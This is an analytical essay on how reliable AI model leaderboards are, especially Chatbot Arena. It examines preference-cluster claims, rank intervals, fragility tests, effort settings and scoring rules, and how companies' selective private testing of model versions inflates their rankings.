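Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, make a much stronger claim about the real votes. They used about 89,000 votes with a winner from the same 2025 release, covering 52 models and prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one global Bradley-Terry ranking and 388 others, each for a group of votes defined by language, language family, task, or both language and task.

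Moondra and colleagues say that a ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner at least a chosen probability of winning. The threshold marked on their chart is 65%. Five rankings together cover over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covers 21%. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five clusters of preferences.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it. Suppose every vote were a coin toss and someone drew up five random rankings with wide gaps between the models. Each ranking would put the winner of a given vote above the loser half the time, so the chance that at least one of the five did so is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. Five random rankings would therefore cover about as many votes as the five in the paper, even though the votes contained no clusters.

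A ranking also scores lower on this measure when it shows that two models are close. To cover a vote, it must give the winner at least a 65% chance of winning, which under the standard formula requires a lead of at least 108 points. The top 14 models in the global ranking are within 105 points of each other, so the ranking can't cover any vote between two of them, even if the gaps it shows are exactly right.

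Small groups of votes produce the wide gaps that score well on the measure. Moondra and colleagues accepted any group with at least 50 votes. Fifty votes among 52 models give each model about two appearances, and maximum likelihood raises the score of a model that wins both without limit. At the strictest threshold, 95%, the seven selected rankings come from groups such as Malay prompts, Latin prompts and Hungarian prompts about creativity, and none comes from English prompts. Votes on Latin prompts are unlikely to reflect the tastes of a large cluster of Arena users.

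To check against chance, the paper compares rankings fitted to language groups with rankings fitted to random groups of votes and to votes from the same hour. The latter two had much narrower spreads. This would be good evidence that people who write in the same language agree more if the random groups were as small as the language groups. But the paper does not report the sizes of the random groups, and larger groups would have narrower spreads anyway. It also measures coverage on the same votes it used to fit the rankings. Testing the rankings on new votes, against random groups of equal size, would resolve most of these doubts.

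### Cancelled votes and close scores

Moondra and colleagues also report that most votes cancel out, meaning that each vote for one model over another is matched by a vote the other way. The share is given as nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72.28% in the text. Even if 72% of votes cancel, the more popular model in a pair still wins about 64% of the votes on average. A population of identical users would produce the same result if every pair of models were 100 Elo points apart.

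How a site pairs its models also matters. *Chatbot Arena* describes concentrating votes on models of similar strength, because those are the hardest to separate. Close contests produce more votes that cancel out and fewer confident predictions, whoever is voting. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it can't explain the differences between languages. Arena's April 2026 policy is more even. It usually gives public models the same chance of appearing, with extra votes for new and leading ones.

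Another claim in the abstract is that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 53%. In the text, this is based on a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's site in May. A 50-point gap implies a win probability of 57%, but the paper gets 53% because it uses e instead of 10 in the Elo formula. In the paper's own global ranking, the gap is 268 points, which implies that the first-place model would beat the fiftieth 82% of the time.

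A contest can also be close without being uncertain, because enough votes can make us quite sure that a model wins 53% of the time. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which applies the site's ranking code to the same release, ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with an interval that doesn't overlap those of the other nine models in the top ten.

### A varied shortlist

Moondra and colleagues' most practical idea is to recommend a small portfolio of models instead of the top few in a ranking. According to the abstract, a portfolio of six covers twice as many votes as the global top six. The table below compares the global list with the one from their greedy method, which repeatedly adds the model that covers the most votes not yet covered. The percentages are running totals.

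| Place | Greedy portfolio | Votes covered | Global ranking | Votes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek R1 | 29.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 mini | 38.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 11.3% |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% | Grok 4 | 12.1% |
| 4 | o3 | 52.8% | o3 | 16.3% |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 17.8% |
| 6 | Grok 3 preview | 61.1% | DeepSeek R1 | 20.9% |

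On these numbers, the greedy portfolio covers nearly three times as many votes. A second method based on integer programming reaches 39.3% with six models, which is closer to the abstract's figure of "twice".

The two columns can't be based on the same measure. DeepSeek R1 alone covers 29.5% of votes in the greedy column, but the global top six covers only 20.9%, even though it includes DeepSeek R1 and a list must cover at least as many votes as any of its members. The percentages are also partly guesswork, because each vote compares only two models and the researchers had to estimate from their 389 rankings what the voter would have thought of the other 50.

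The model names in the table are better evidence than the percentages. Three of the global top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A person who dislikes one of them will probably dislike the others, so trying all three is a poor use of time. The greedy portfolio's six models come from five companies, so someone with unusual tastes has a better chance of finding one they like, even if nobody can say how many more users the portfolio would satisfy.

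### Smaller groups have fewer votes

One remedy for a misleading average is to publish separate rankings. Arena does this for many tasks and languages, and it works for large groups of users. Its software and IT table for 22 November 2026 uses 3.1 million votes and differs enough from the general table to matter to a programmer. No OpenAI model is in the general top 15, but GPT-6.1 Sol is 11th for software and GPT-6 Astra is 15th. Claude Fable 5.2 is eighth in the general table but missing from the software top 15. But the same four models lead both tables, so a programmer who only wanted a few good models to try could have used either.

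Ranking models for smaller groups of users is harder because there are fewer votes. On 21 December 2025, Arena's French table had 52,096 votes spread over 178 models. The model in first place, from Baidu, had 179 votes, and Arena estimated that its true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 38. A French speaker looking for the best model in French might have done better with the general ranking, which measures something slightly different from what they want but is far more precise.

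Splitting the votes by group brings each ranking closer to what that group wants but leaves fewer votes to estimate it with. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so scores based on a hundredth of the votes are about ten times as uncertain. Splitting helps only when the group's preferences differ from the average by more than the uncertainty it adds. They probably did for software in late 2026, but it was impossible to tell for French in late 2025, at least for models with a few hundred votes.

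### A ranking for each prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, try to get around this trade-off. In their example, only 0.6% of Arena prompts are about SQL, a language for querying databases, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Collecting that many on SQL would take around a million votes in total, and a narrower topic, such as joining SQL tables, would take even more.

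So they don't split the votes at all. They train a language model to read a prompt and produce a Bradley-Terry score for every AI model on that prompt:

probability that A beats B on prompt z = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B(z) − β_A(z)))

The formula is the ordinary one, except that the scores now depend on z. Frick and colleagues took small existing language models and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each AI model. They trained these modified models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 AI models, again by maximum likelihood. The system can produce a ranking for a prompt that nobody has voted on because it has learned from votes on similar prompts.

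The system can also rank models for a particular person or company. Given a set of their past prompts, it predicts how often each model would beat every other on those prompts, then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking to the predictions. For the Chinese and math categories, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to a ranking based on thousands of votes. The prompts don't have to come with votes, though the system had already trained on many votes of the same kind.

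Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes held out of training. The average ranking predicted these votes better than treating every outcome as equally likely, and taking the prompt into account added an improvement several times as large. This is better evidence of real differences than the coverage figures in Moondra and colleagues, because a system that had memorized noise would have done badly on new votes.

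They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, and entered it on Arena in January 2025 as if it were a single model. It tended to send math to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to an experimental Gemini model. The best version scored 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the strongest individual model it could choose. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, another version beat every individual model in its pool.

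The router's 25-point lead over the top-ranked model means it would win about 54% of the time. So the best model varied a good deal from prompt to prompt, but an average visitor lost little by always using the top-ranked one. The loss was larger for some kinds of work. When Frick and colleagues compared the router and the single models by their weakest categories, the router's lead grew to 51 points, a win rate of about 57%. A better router might have gained more, and the models of late 2026 may be either more or less specialized than those tested.

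The system ranks models using the prompt but no information about the person who typed it. If 60% of people want a brief answer to a question and 40% want a long one, its ranking for that question still averages the two preferences. A company's past prompts can show that it mostly asks about SQL, but not necessarily whether its staff like long explanations. If both groups in Haghtalab and colleagues' divided population typed the same prompts, the system would still rank the 40% group's favourite model last.

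## When a difference in rank is a real difference

Huang compared coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. One agent solved 396 of them (79.2%) and another solved 394 (78.8%). A ranking puts the first agent higher, but another 500 problems of the same kind might have put the second one ahead. Sampling error is the part of a score that depends on which problems happened to be in the test.

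If an agent solves each problem with probability p, its score on n problems typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. For these agents, that is 1.8 percentage points. If the scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.6 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 5 points, which is more than ten times the lead.

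The margin matters to anyone who wants to know which agent will do better on other problems, but someone who cares only about these 500 can ignore it, because the first agent did solve more of them.

### Comparing the agents problem by problem

The 5-point margin is too wide because both agents took the same test. A test with many hard problems lowers both scores, and comparing the agents problem by problem removes this shared effect. Only the problems that exactly one agent solved affect the lead. If, out of n problems, the first agent alone solved b and the second alone solved c, the first agent's lead is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n.

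The table shows the margin for several possible amounts of disagreement, each with the same two-problem lead.

| Problems that only one agent solved | Split | 95% margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 166 (expected if the agents' successes were unrelated) | 84 to 82 | 5.1 points |
| 102 | 52 to 50 | 4.0 points |
| 42 | 22 to 20 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 1.2 points |

Pairing can show that a moderate lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If it narrowed the margin of error from 5 points to 2.5, for example, a 3-point lead would fall outside it. But pairing can't do this for a lead of two problems out of 500. Even if the agents agreed on 498 problems and only the first agent solved the other two, that would be no more surprising than a coin landing the same way twice.

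### From pairs to a rank interval

A rank interval is the range of positions a model could hold, given the uncertainty in the data. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build one from pairwise tests. They start with a single task, meaning a whole dataset or exam subject with many questions.

Suppose we want to find the interval for one of 20 models. We compare it with each of the other 19, question by question, and test whether the rival is better and whether it is worse. If all 20 models were equally good, 19 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false finding on average. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore use Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are more tests. They allow a 2.5% chance of error across the tests for better rivals and another 2.5% across the tests for worse ones. In each group, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.025/19,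 or about 0.0013, the next smallest must be at most 0.025/18, and so on until one fails.

We then count how many rivals are clearly better than the model and how many are clearly worse. If, in a table of 20 models, three are clearly better and eleven are clearly worse, the model's rank interval is 4 to 9.

The width varies a lot between subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini could not separate any of 15 language models from the others on MMLU's abstract algebra questions, but the same models fell into several distinct groups on high school macroeconomics.

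The 95% guarantee applies to each model separately, but it does not hold for a model that a reader picks because it came first, since coming first is partly luck.

The bootstrap is a popular shortcut. We draw a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and rank the models again. After doing this many times, we keep the middle 95% of each model's ranks as its interval. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied. With ties, that fell to 66%, while the method based on pairwise tests stayed at 98%.

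When models are tied, resampling can make their rank intervals too narrow, because every new set of questions is drawn from the original one. If five equally good models share the top of the table, a valid interval for each must run from 1 to 5. But one of them was probably lucky on the original questions and will tend to be lucky on the resampled ones too, so its interval may stop short of fifth place. With 30 models and a 95% target, coverage was about 57% whether each model had 10 results or 200.

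### The top ten on SWE-bench Verified

Huang tested all 45 pairs among the ten agents with the highest raw scores. A pair counted as stable only if one agent led by at least 2 points with all code repositories weighted equally, the 95% interval for that lead excluded zero, and the reweighting did not change the conclusion.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Stable | 5 |
| Dependent on the mix of tasks | 1 |
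| Unresolved | 39 |

If all ten agents were equally good, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance, so five is not many. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for all 45 comparisons at once, none excluded zero.

Some of this uncertainty comes from Huang's choice of weights. When every repository counts equally, a few problems from a small repository can change the score a lot. For the agent that fell from 79.2% to 76.8% under these weights, the interval runs from 69.0% to 83.3%. That is about twice as wide as for its raw score, so comparing raw scores might have resolved a few more pairs. The 2-point rule also leaves a pair unresolved when the lead is certain but small.

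Other benchmarks gave different results. On AgentRewardBench, four of the six pairs that Huang could compare were stable. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, none of the six pairs were stable. "Unresolved" means that the data can't show which of two agents is better, not that they are equally good.

### How Arena shows ties

Arena gives every model a unique rank and, beside it, a "rank spread" based on the confidence intervals around the scores. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

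In Neuhof and Benjamini's analysis of votes that Arena released in 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked second, with an interval from 1,076 to 1,089 points. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval was entirely above that, so o3's best possible rank was 2. Six other models had intervals that reached above 1,076, so its worst possible rank was 7. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked seventh, with possible ranks from 2 to 8. Arena treats these two models as tied, even though they are five places apart in the rank column.

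Arena's rule that two scores' intervals must not overlap is strict for a single pair. If the scores have equal and independent errors, their intervals separate only when the gap is at least 3.9 times the standard error of one score, while an ordinary test needs 2.8 times. The extra caution is roughly what a correction for nine comparisons would add. A table of 45 models needs a larger correction, so some rank ranges should be slightly wider. When Neuhof and Benjamini applied Holm's correction to the same votes, about half of the ranges stayed the same and most of the others widened a little. GPT-4.1's, for example, went from 10–19 to 9–20, so Arena's simpler rule is a good approximation here.

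### Checking the table while results come in

Ordinary rank intervals assume that the tester decides in advance how many questions to ask and calculates the intervals once. In practice, people look at a table as it fills up and may stop when the order seems clear. Every look is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference, so testers who stop when a result looks decisive will often stop on a false one.

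Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. With one planned look at the results, standard intervals were wrong in under 4% of runs, within the 5% limit. With 200 looks, they were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. Their own method was wrong in 1.6%.

Their method works like a series of bets. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets on each question, wagering that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method discards an ordering of the models once the money on the bets that should fail under it has grown, on average, to 20 times the starting amount. It reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on. The 5% limit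 covers the whole evaluation, however often anyone checks the results.

This also saves testing, because tests on a model can stop once the question about it is answered. On MMLU, determining which of 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation.

The guarantee requires a fixed list of models that all answer the same questions. It suits a laboratory running a benchmark but not a leaderboard that adds models every week. It also does not cover votes between pairs of answers.

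### Noise and real variation between tasks

More data reduces sampling error, but it can't remove real differences between tasks. Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 2 points, and its true lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the leads follow a bell curve, A is better on 58% of tasks and B on 42%. With unlimited data we would know A's average lead exactly, but B would still be better on 42% of tasks.

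For this reason, Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a separate range that predicts a model's rank on a new task. They take the rank intervals from all the tasks tested, sort the lower and upper ends separately, and cut off the extremes, about a quarter at each end in their examples. The range is guaranteed only a 45% chance of containing the model's rank on a new task, although it did better in simulations. The guarantee assumes that the new task is of the same general kind as the old ones.

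Their simulations separate two sources of uncertainty, noise and real variation. With ten models, 20 tasks and 10 results per task, the average range covered 84% of the table. Increasing the results to 200 per task removed much of the noise and reduced the range to 46%. Then tripling the number of tasks to 60 only reduced it to 45%, because the remaining variation was mostly real.

Two models can have the same range of ranks for different reasons. On TabArena, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, CatBoost and RealMLP had identical predicted ranges. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most individual datasets, while RealMLP's was quite precise on some and uncertain on others. RealMLP's rank tended to be more precise when the task was to predict a number, so someone with that kind of task would learn more from the ranges for individual datasets than from the combined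 range.

### Three tests of a lead

Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers who call a model "state of the art" usually imply more than a higher average. Oh tests three of these implied claims for each pair of models:

- Effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. A lead fails at 0.2 or less.
- Win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins. It fails at 60% or less.
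- Breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase the lead. It fails at 20% or less.

Suppose A beats B by 15 points on one task and by 1 point on three others, but loses by 1 point on the remaining six. A's average lead is 1.2 points and the effect size is about 0.24, which passes the effect-size test. A fails the other two tests because it wins only 40% of the tasks, and removing the 15-point task reverses the order.

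Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails at least one test. Oh applied the tests to the leading models, usually the top 20, on ten benchmarks. The last column shows how often the Wilcoxon test, a standard significance test, found a difference.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fragile pairs | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 39% | 75% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 42% | 64% |
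| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, predicting numbers | 13 | 58% | 38% |
| TabArena, several categories | 8 | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, two categories | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 72 | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 75% | 65% |

Across all ten, about 52% of the 1,702 comparisons were fragile. The two language-model benchmarks, HELM MMLU and LiveBench, were both below 50%. The video, tabular-data and forecasting benchmarks raise the overall figure, partly because TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice.

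The last two columns measure different things. In the final row, at least 40% of pairs were significant and fragile, so the models really differed but the average lead was a poor guide to individual tasks. On Open ASR, at least 45% of pairs passed all three of Oh's tests without being significant, because eight tasks are too few to rule out luck.

Oh argues that the thresholds are lenient. Earlier work recommended requiring a win rate of 75% before claiming that one method is better, an effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and 20% is a standard cut-off for a fragile estimate. Oh also argues that the tests catch different problems and that the results hold under looser thresholds. Even with the win-rate threshold lowered to 50%, between 35% and 75% of pairs are fragile, depending on the benchmark.

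The last argument is weaker than it looks, because Oh loosens only one threshold at a time and a pair counts as fragile if it fails any one test. If the lead follows a bell curve across tasks, a win rate of 60% corresponds to an effect size of about 0.25, and a breakdown point of 20% to about 0.35. The three tests are then three cut-offs on a single scale, and loosening the win-rate threshold changes nothing because the breakdown test is stricter. The breakdown test had the highest failure rate on eight of the ten benchmarks. Oh also writes that fragility stays above 50% on all ten benchmarks even with the most lenient individual threshold, but that can't be right, since four are below 50% at the default thresholds.

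Even so, the tests are useful as descriptions. A rank alone doesn't show that a model is "first on average, but ahead on only 55% of tasks." Oh accepts that picking the model with the best average is often reasonable, and objects mainly to broad claims of superiority.

Adding tasks does not solve the problem. When Oh used random subsets of MMLU's 57 subjects, 30% of pairs were fragile with 7 subjects and 39% with all 57. More tasks improve the estimate of the effect size but don't make the effect larger.

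### Removing a few votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of how few votes would have to be deleted to change the model in first place. In historical Chatbot Arena data from the GPT-4 era, deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation confirms every reversal they report, but the method can miss others. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, were notably harder to overturn. Rankings from human votes and from AI judges were about equally sensitive overall.

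The two-vote result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers chose the most damaging votes. Deleting two at random would almost never matter. If two equally good models meet 1,000 times, the difference between their win totals typically varies by about 32 through luck alone. A lead that two votes can overturn is well within that range, so a rank interval would already show a tie.

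Checking whether deleting a few votes would change the order is more informative when a lead is statistically clear. Suppose A wins 51,000 of 100,000 votes against B. That lead is more than six standard errors from zero, so luck is an implausible explanation. But removing 2,000 of A's wins, 2% of the total, would erase it. If 2% of the votes came from bots, or from people whose needs differ from the reader's, the order could be wrong for that reader even though sampling error is tiny.

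### Why the top is the least certain part

Rankings tend to be least certain at the top, where most readers look. On HELM MMLU, Oh found that 53% of comparisons among the top 10 models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60. Khosravi and Huo found a similar pattern on older open-weight models. Their table shows how much of the final order their method had established halfway through each benchmark.

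| Benchmark | Top 20 models | All 395 models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | 49% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 22% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 55% |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 48% |

Leading models are hard to rank mainly because they are close together, which also makes benchmarks agree less about their order. Comparing them with a larger group exaggerates the contrast, because the larger group includes pairs that are far apart and easy to separate. Twenty neighbouring models from the middle of the table might be just as hard to order as the top twenty.

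However, the model in first place is often there partly because of luck, which inflates the top score more than scores in the middle. Suppose ten agents can each solve 79% of problems in the long run, and each takes a separate test of 500 problems. The best of the ten will score almost 82% on average, although none of them is better than the others. If they share a test, some of the luck is common to all of them, so the effect is smaller but doesn't disappear. New models add to the uncertainty on voting sites because they can reach the top before they have many votes.

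A model can still rank clearly first. In the 2025 Arena votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place even after correction for multiple comparisons, while several models in the middle of the table could have ranked anywhere from 10th to 20th.

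## What each entry in the table stands for, and who chooses it

Even a narrow rank interval applies only to the exact system the tester ran and the rules the tester chose. The name in the table usually identifies only part of that system, and on some leaderboards the model's developer chooses which version appears.

### One model, many configurations

Huang points out that an entry in a table of AI agents is a configuration of a model, its prompts, tools, stopping rule and budget. Two entries can share a model and differ in everything else. To credit a lead to the model alone, a tester would have to run several models with the same surrounding software, and each model with several kinds of software.

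The effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers, can matter more than the choice of model. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, which put it first in October. At low effort it scores 35, one point below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, at maximum effort. Opus 5.5 costs an average of $10.04 per task at maximum effort and $0.98 at low effort. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at maximum effort and costs $1.27 per task. Someone who chose Opus 5.5 because it ranked first, then ran it at low effort to save money, would pay 29 cents less per task than for Sol and get a score 20 points lower.

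The effort setting also affects scores more than it used to. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gains 29 points between low and maximum effort on version 5 of the index, compared with 20 on version 4.3. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain rose from 10 points to 20. Testing models at their highest settings is a sensible way to find out what they can do, but many customers will never pay for those settings.

Arena often includes the effort setting in a model's name, but the same model can have different settings in different tables. Arena listed Opus 5.5 at high effort in the text table, maximum in the web development table and medium in the search table. If it ranks lower for search than for web development, the cause could be the effort setting rather than the kind of work. Some of Arena's coding entries also include the name of the software used with the model, such as OpenAI's Codex.

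Prompts can change the order too. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. These models take a short instruction, the prompt, along with the text, and the benchmark lets developers supply their own. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried about 40 suitable prompts on each of 11 datasets. One model, bge-large, rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompt on each dataset and the others kept their defaults.

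If one person chose the best instructions for one model and the worst for the other five, any of the six models could come first, including the one that normally came last. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this as an upper bound, since developers on a real leaderboard control only their own instructions. The models were also small, and larger ones may be less sensitive. A good instruction can raise a score by up to 10 percentage points, and a customer who uses the same instruction benefits too. The published score is misleading mainly for customers who write their own instructions and don't test them.

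For open-weight models, the result can even depend on which company's computers run the model. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, ran the same model through two hosting companies on 128 office tasks. It scored 26.12 with one host and 62.25 with the other. The first host accepted at most four images per request, while the test could require thirteen. The second cut off answers at 32,768 tokens (pieces of words), an eighth of the length it advertised. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and short text questions would not have run into either limit. Still, anyone who picks an open-weight model from a table and then looks for the cheapest host may end up with a different setup from the one that was ranked.

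### How many attempts count, and who grades them

Even with the configuration fixed, a tester must decide what counts as success. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of single attempts. Agent X has a 70% chance on every task, while Agent Y always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
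| X | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% |

X and Y tie in a ranking by single attempts, but X is far better for a programmer who can check each result and try again. A company that wants to automate the tasks a model can do and leave the others to people would do far better with Y.

On tau2-bench, a test of customer service agents, Huang found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts worked raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. A company that reported its agent's results this way could rank above a rival whose agent did much better on single attempts. The rule also suits customer service badly, because a customer whose booking goes wrong does not get three more attempts.

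A stricter scoring rule can reveal differences that single attempts hide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four variants right on all four tries.

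That stricter rule requires 16 correct answers per group. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions, as they do for agent Y. The top five are within 2 points of each other on single tries, but range from 80.5% to 92.4% under the stricter rule. The stricter scores are much more informative for someone who wants to automate simple work.

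A model will probably be more consistent on ordinary easy work than on this test, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

The grader can also change the winner. AgentRewardBench has two sets of grades for the same web agents, and Huang compared them. Human experts' grades put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while grades from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, put OpenAI's GPT-4o first. GPT-4o mini may have favoured a model from its own company, or it may have missed failures that the experts noticed, and one disagreement is not enough to tell which. Either way, a reader who sees only the AI judge's ranking cannot tell that the experts would have chosen a different winner.

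### The best of 27 versions

The tester makes most of the choices described so far, but on Arena companies make some of them, because they can test several unreleased versions of a model and release whichever they like. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 such tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Arena's main site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested between January and March. Including Arena's image table, Meta had 43 private versions. The scores of versions that a company did not release stayed private. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

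As in the example of the ten equally good agents, the highest of many scores is partly luck. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of s. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average exceed the true level by:

excess = c × s

Here c depends only on the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50, so the first few versions add most of the excess.

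We can estimate s, the standard error, from the Bradley-Terry formula. It is about 347/√n Elo points after n votes when a model faces equally strong rivals whose scores are already well known.

| Votes per version | Standard error | Average excess for the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 7 points |

A 13-point gain would raise a model's win rate against an equal rival from 50% to only about 52%. But the top 15 models in Arena's text table in late November were within 34 points of each other, so the same gain could easily move a model up several places.

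Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They entered the same small Cohere model under two code names, and it scored 1,069 under one and 1,052 under the other, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Two identical entries with margins that wide would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

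### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from spring 2025, disputes much of this. It correctly points out that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can enter the same model many times and keep the best result benefits from random variation in the scores.

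LMArena's reply is stronger on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own simulation, the excess was about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

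Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes two reasons a version may score highest: it may have been lucky, or it may really be better. Helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. A simple model can separate luck from real differences. If the versions' true levels have a standard deviation of t and the random error in their scores has a standard deviation of s, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 2 × √(t² + s²) above the average version. A share t²/(t² + s²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With t at 10 points and s at 6.3, the lead is 24 points, of which 17 are real and 7 are luck.

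The part of a model's score that comes from luck also shrinks as new people vote, while real differences remain. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and gets another 3,000 afterwards, pooling them halves the excess due to luck. Selection is therefore mostly a problem in the first days after a launch, which is also when journalists write about the ranking.

Fairness between companies is a separate question. LMArena said that any company could test as many versions as its system could handle, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues had already reported that they found no private tests by academic laboratories, and that Cohere had run none before testing versions for the study. Equal permission does little for a laboratory that doesn't know about it or can't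 afford to build 27 versions.

Arena had also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by that answer because he thought it didn't address the paper's point. Publishing only the released version's score makes selection possible, since readers never see the scores of the versions the company didn't choose.

In one case, Meta gave Arena an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters, but released a different version to the public. In a statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena would add the public version and tighten its rules. More votes would not have fixed the mismatch, because they would only have made the customised version's score more precise.

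### What Arena has changed since

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site's changelog and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* together show how the rules have developed.

| Date | Rule or change |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2025 | Arena starts a public list of the models it retires from voting. |
| 1 July 2025 | Arena promises to share all the votes behind its public table. |
| 18 September 2025 | Arena labels a score "preliminary" if the model was tested under a code name, until enough new votes arrive after release. |
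| 30 April 2026 | Under the policy of this date, a company that offers a model early on Arena must confirm that the version it later releases will be identical. Arena removes the model if it differs. |
| By late October 2026 | The table accepts only models that are available worldwide from the company that made them. A clause that let companies choose a system prompt, the standing instructions for a model, is gone. |

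The preliminary label addresses the luck in early scores. It is broader than LMArena's first proposal, which would have covered only companies that tested more than ten versions at once. The rule about identical versions addresses the Maverick problem.

But Arena's current policy still allows the main practice, in which companies test multiple versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Outsiders may also find it harder to check the table, because Arena's policy of April 2026 no longer promises to share all the votes and mentions only portions of the data.

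### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the start-up Reka. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all the data. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

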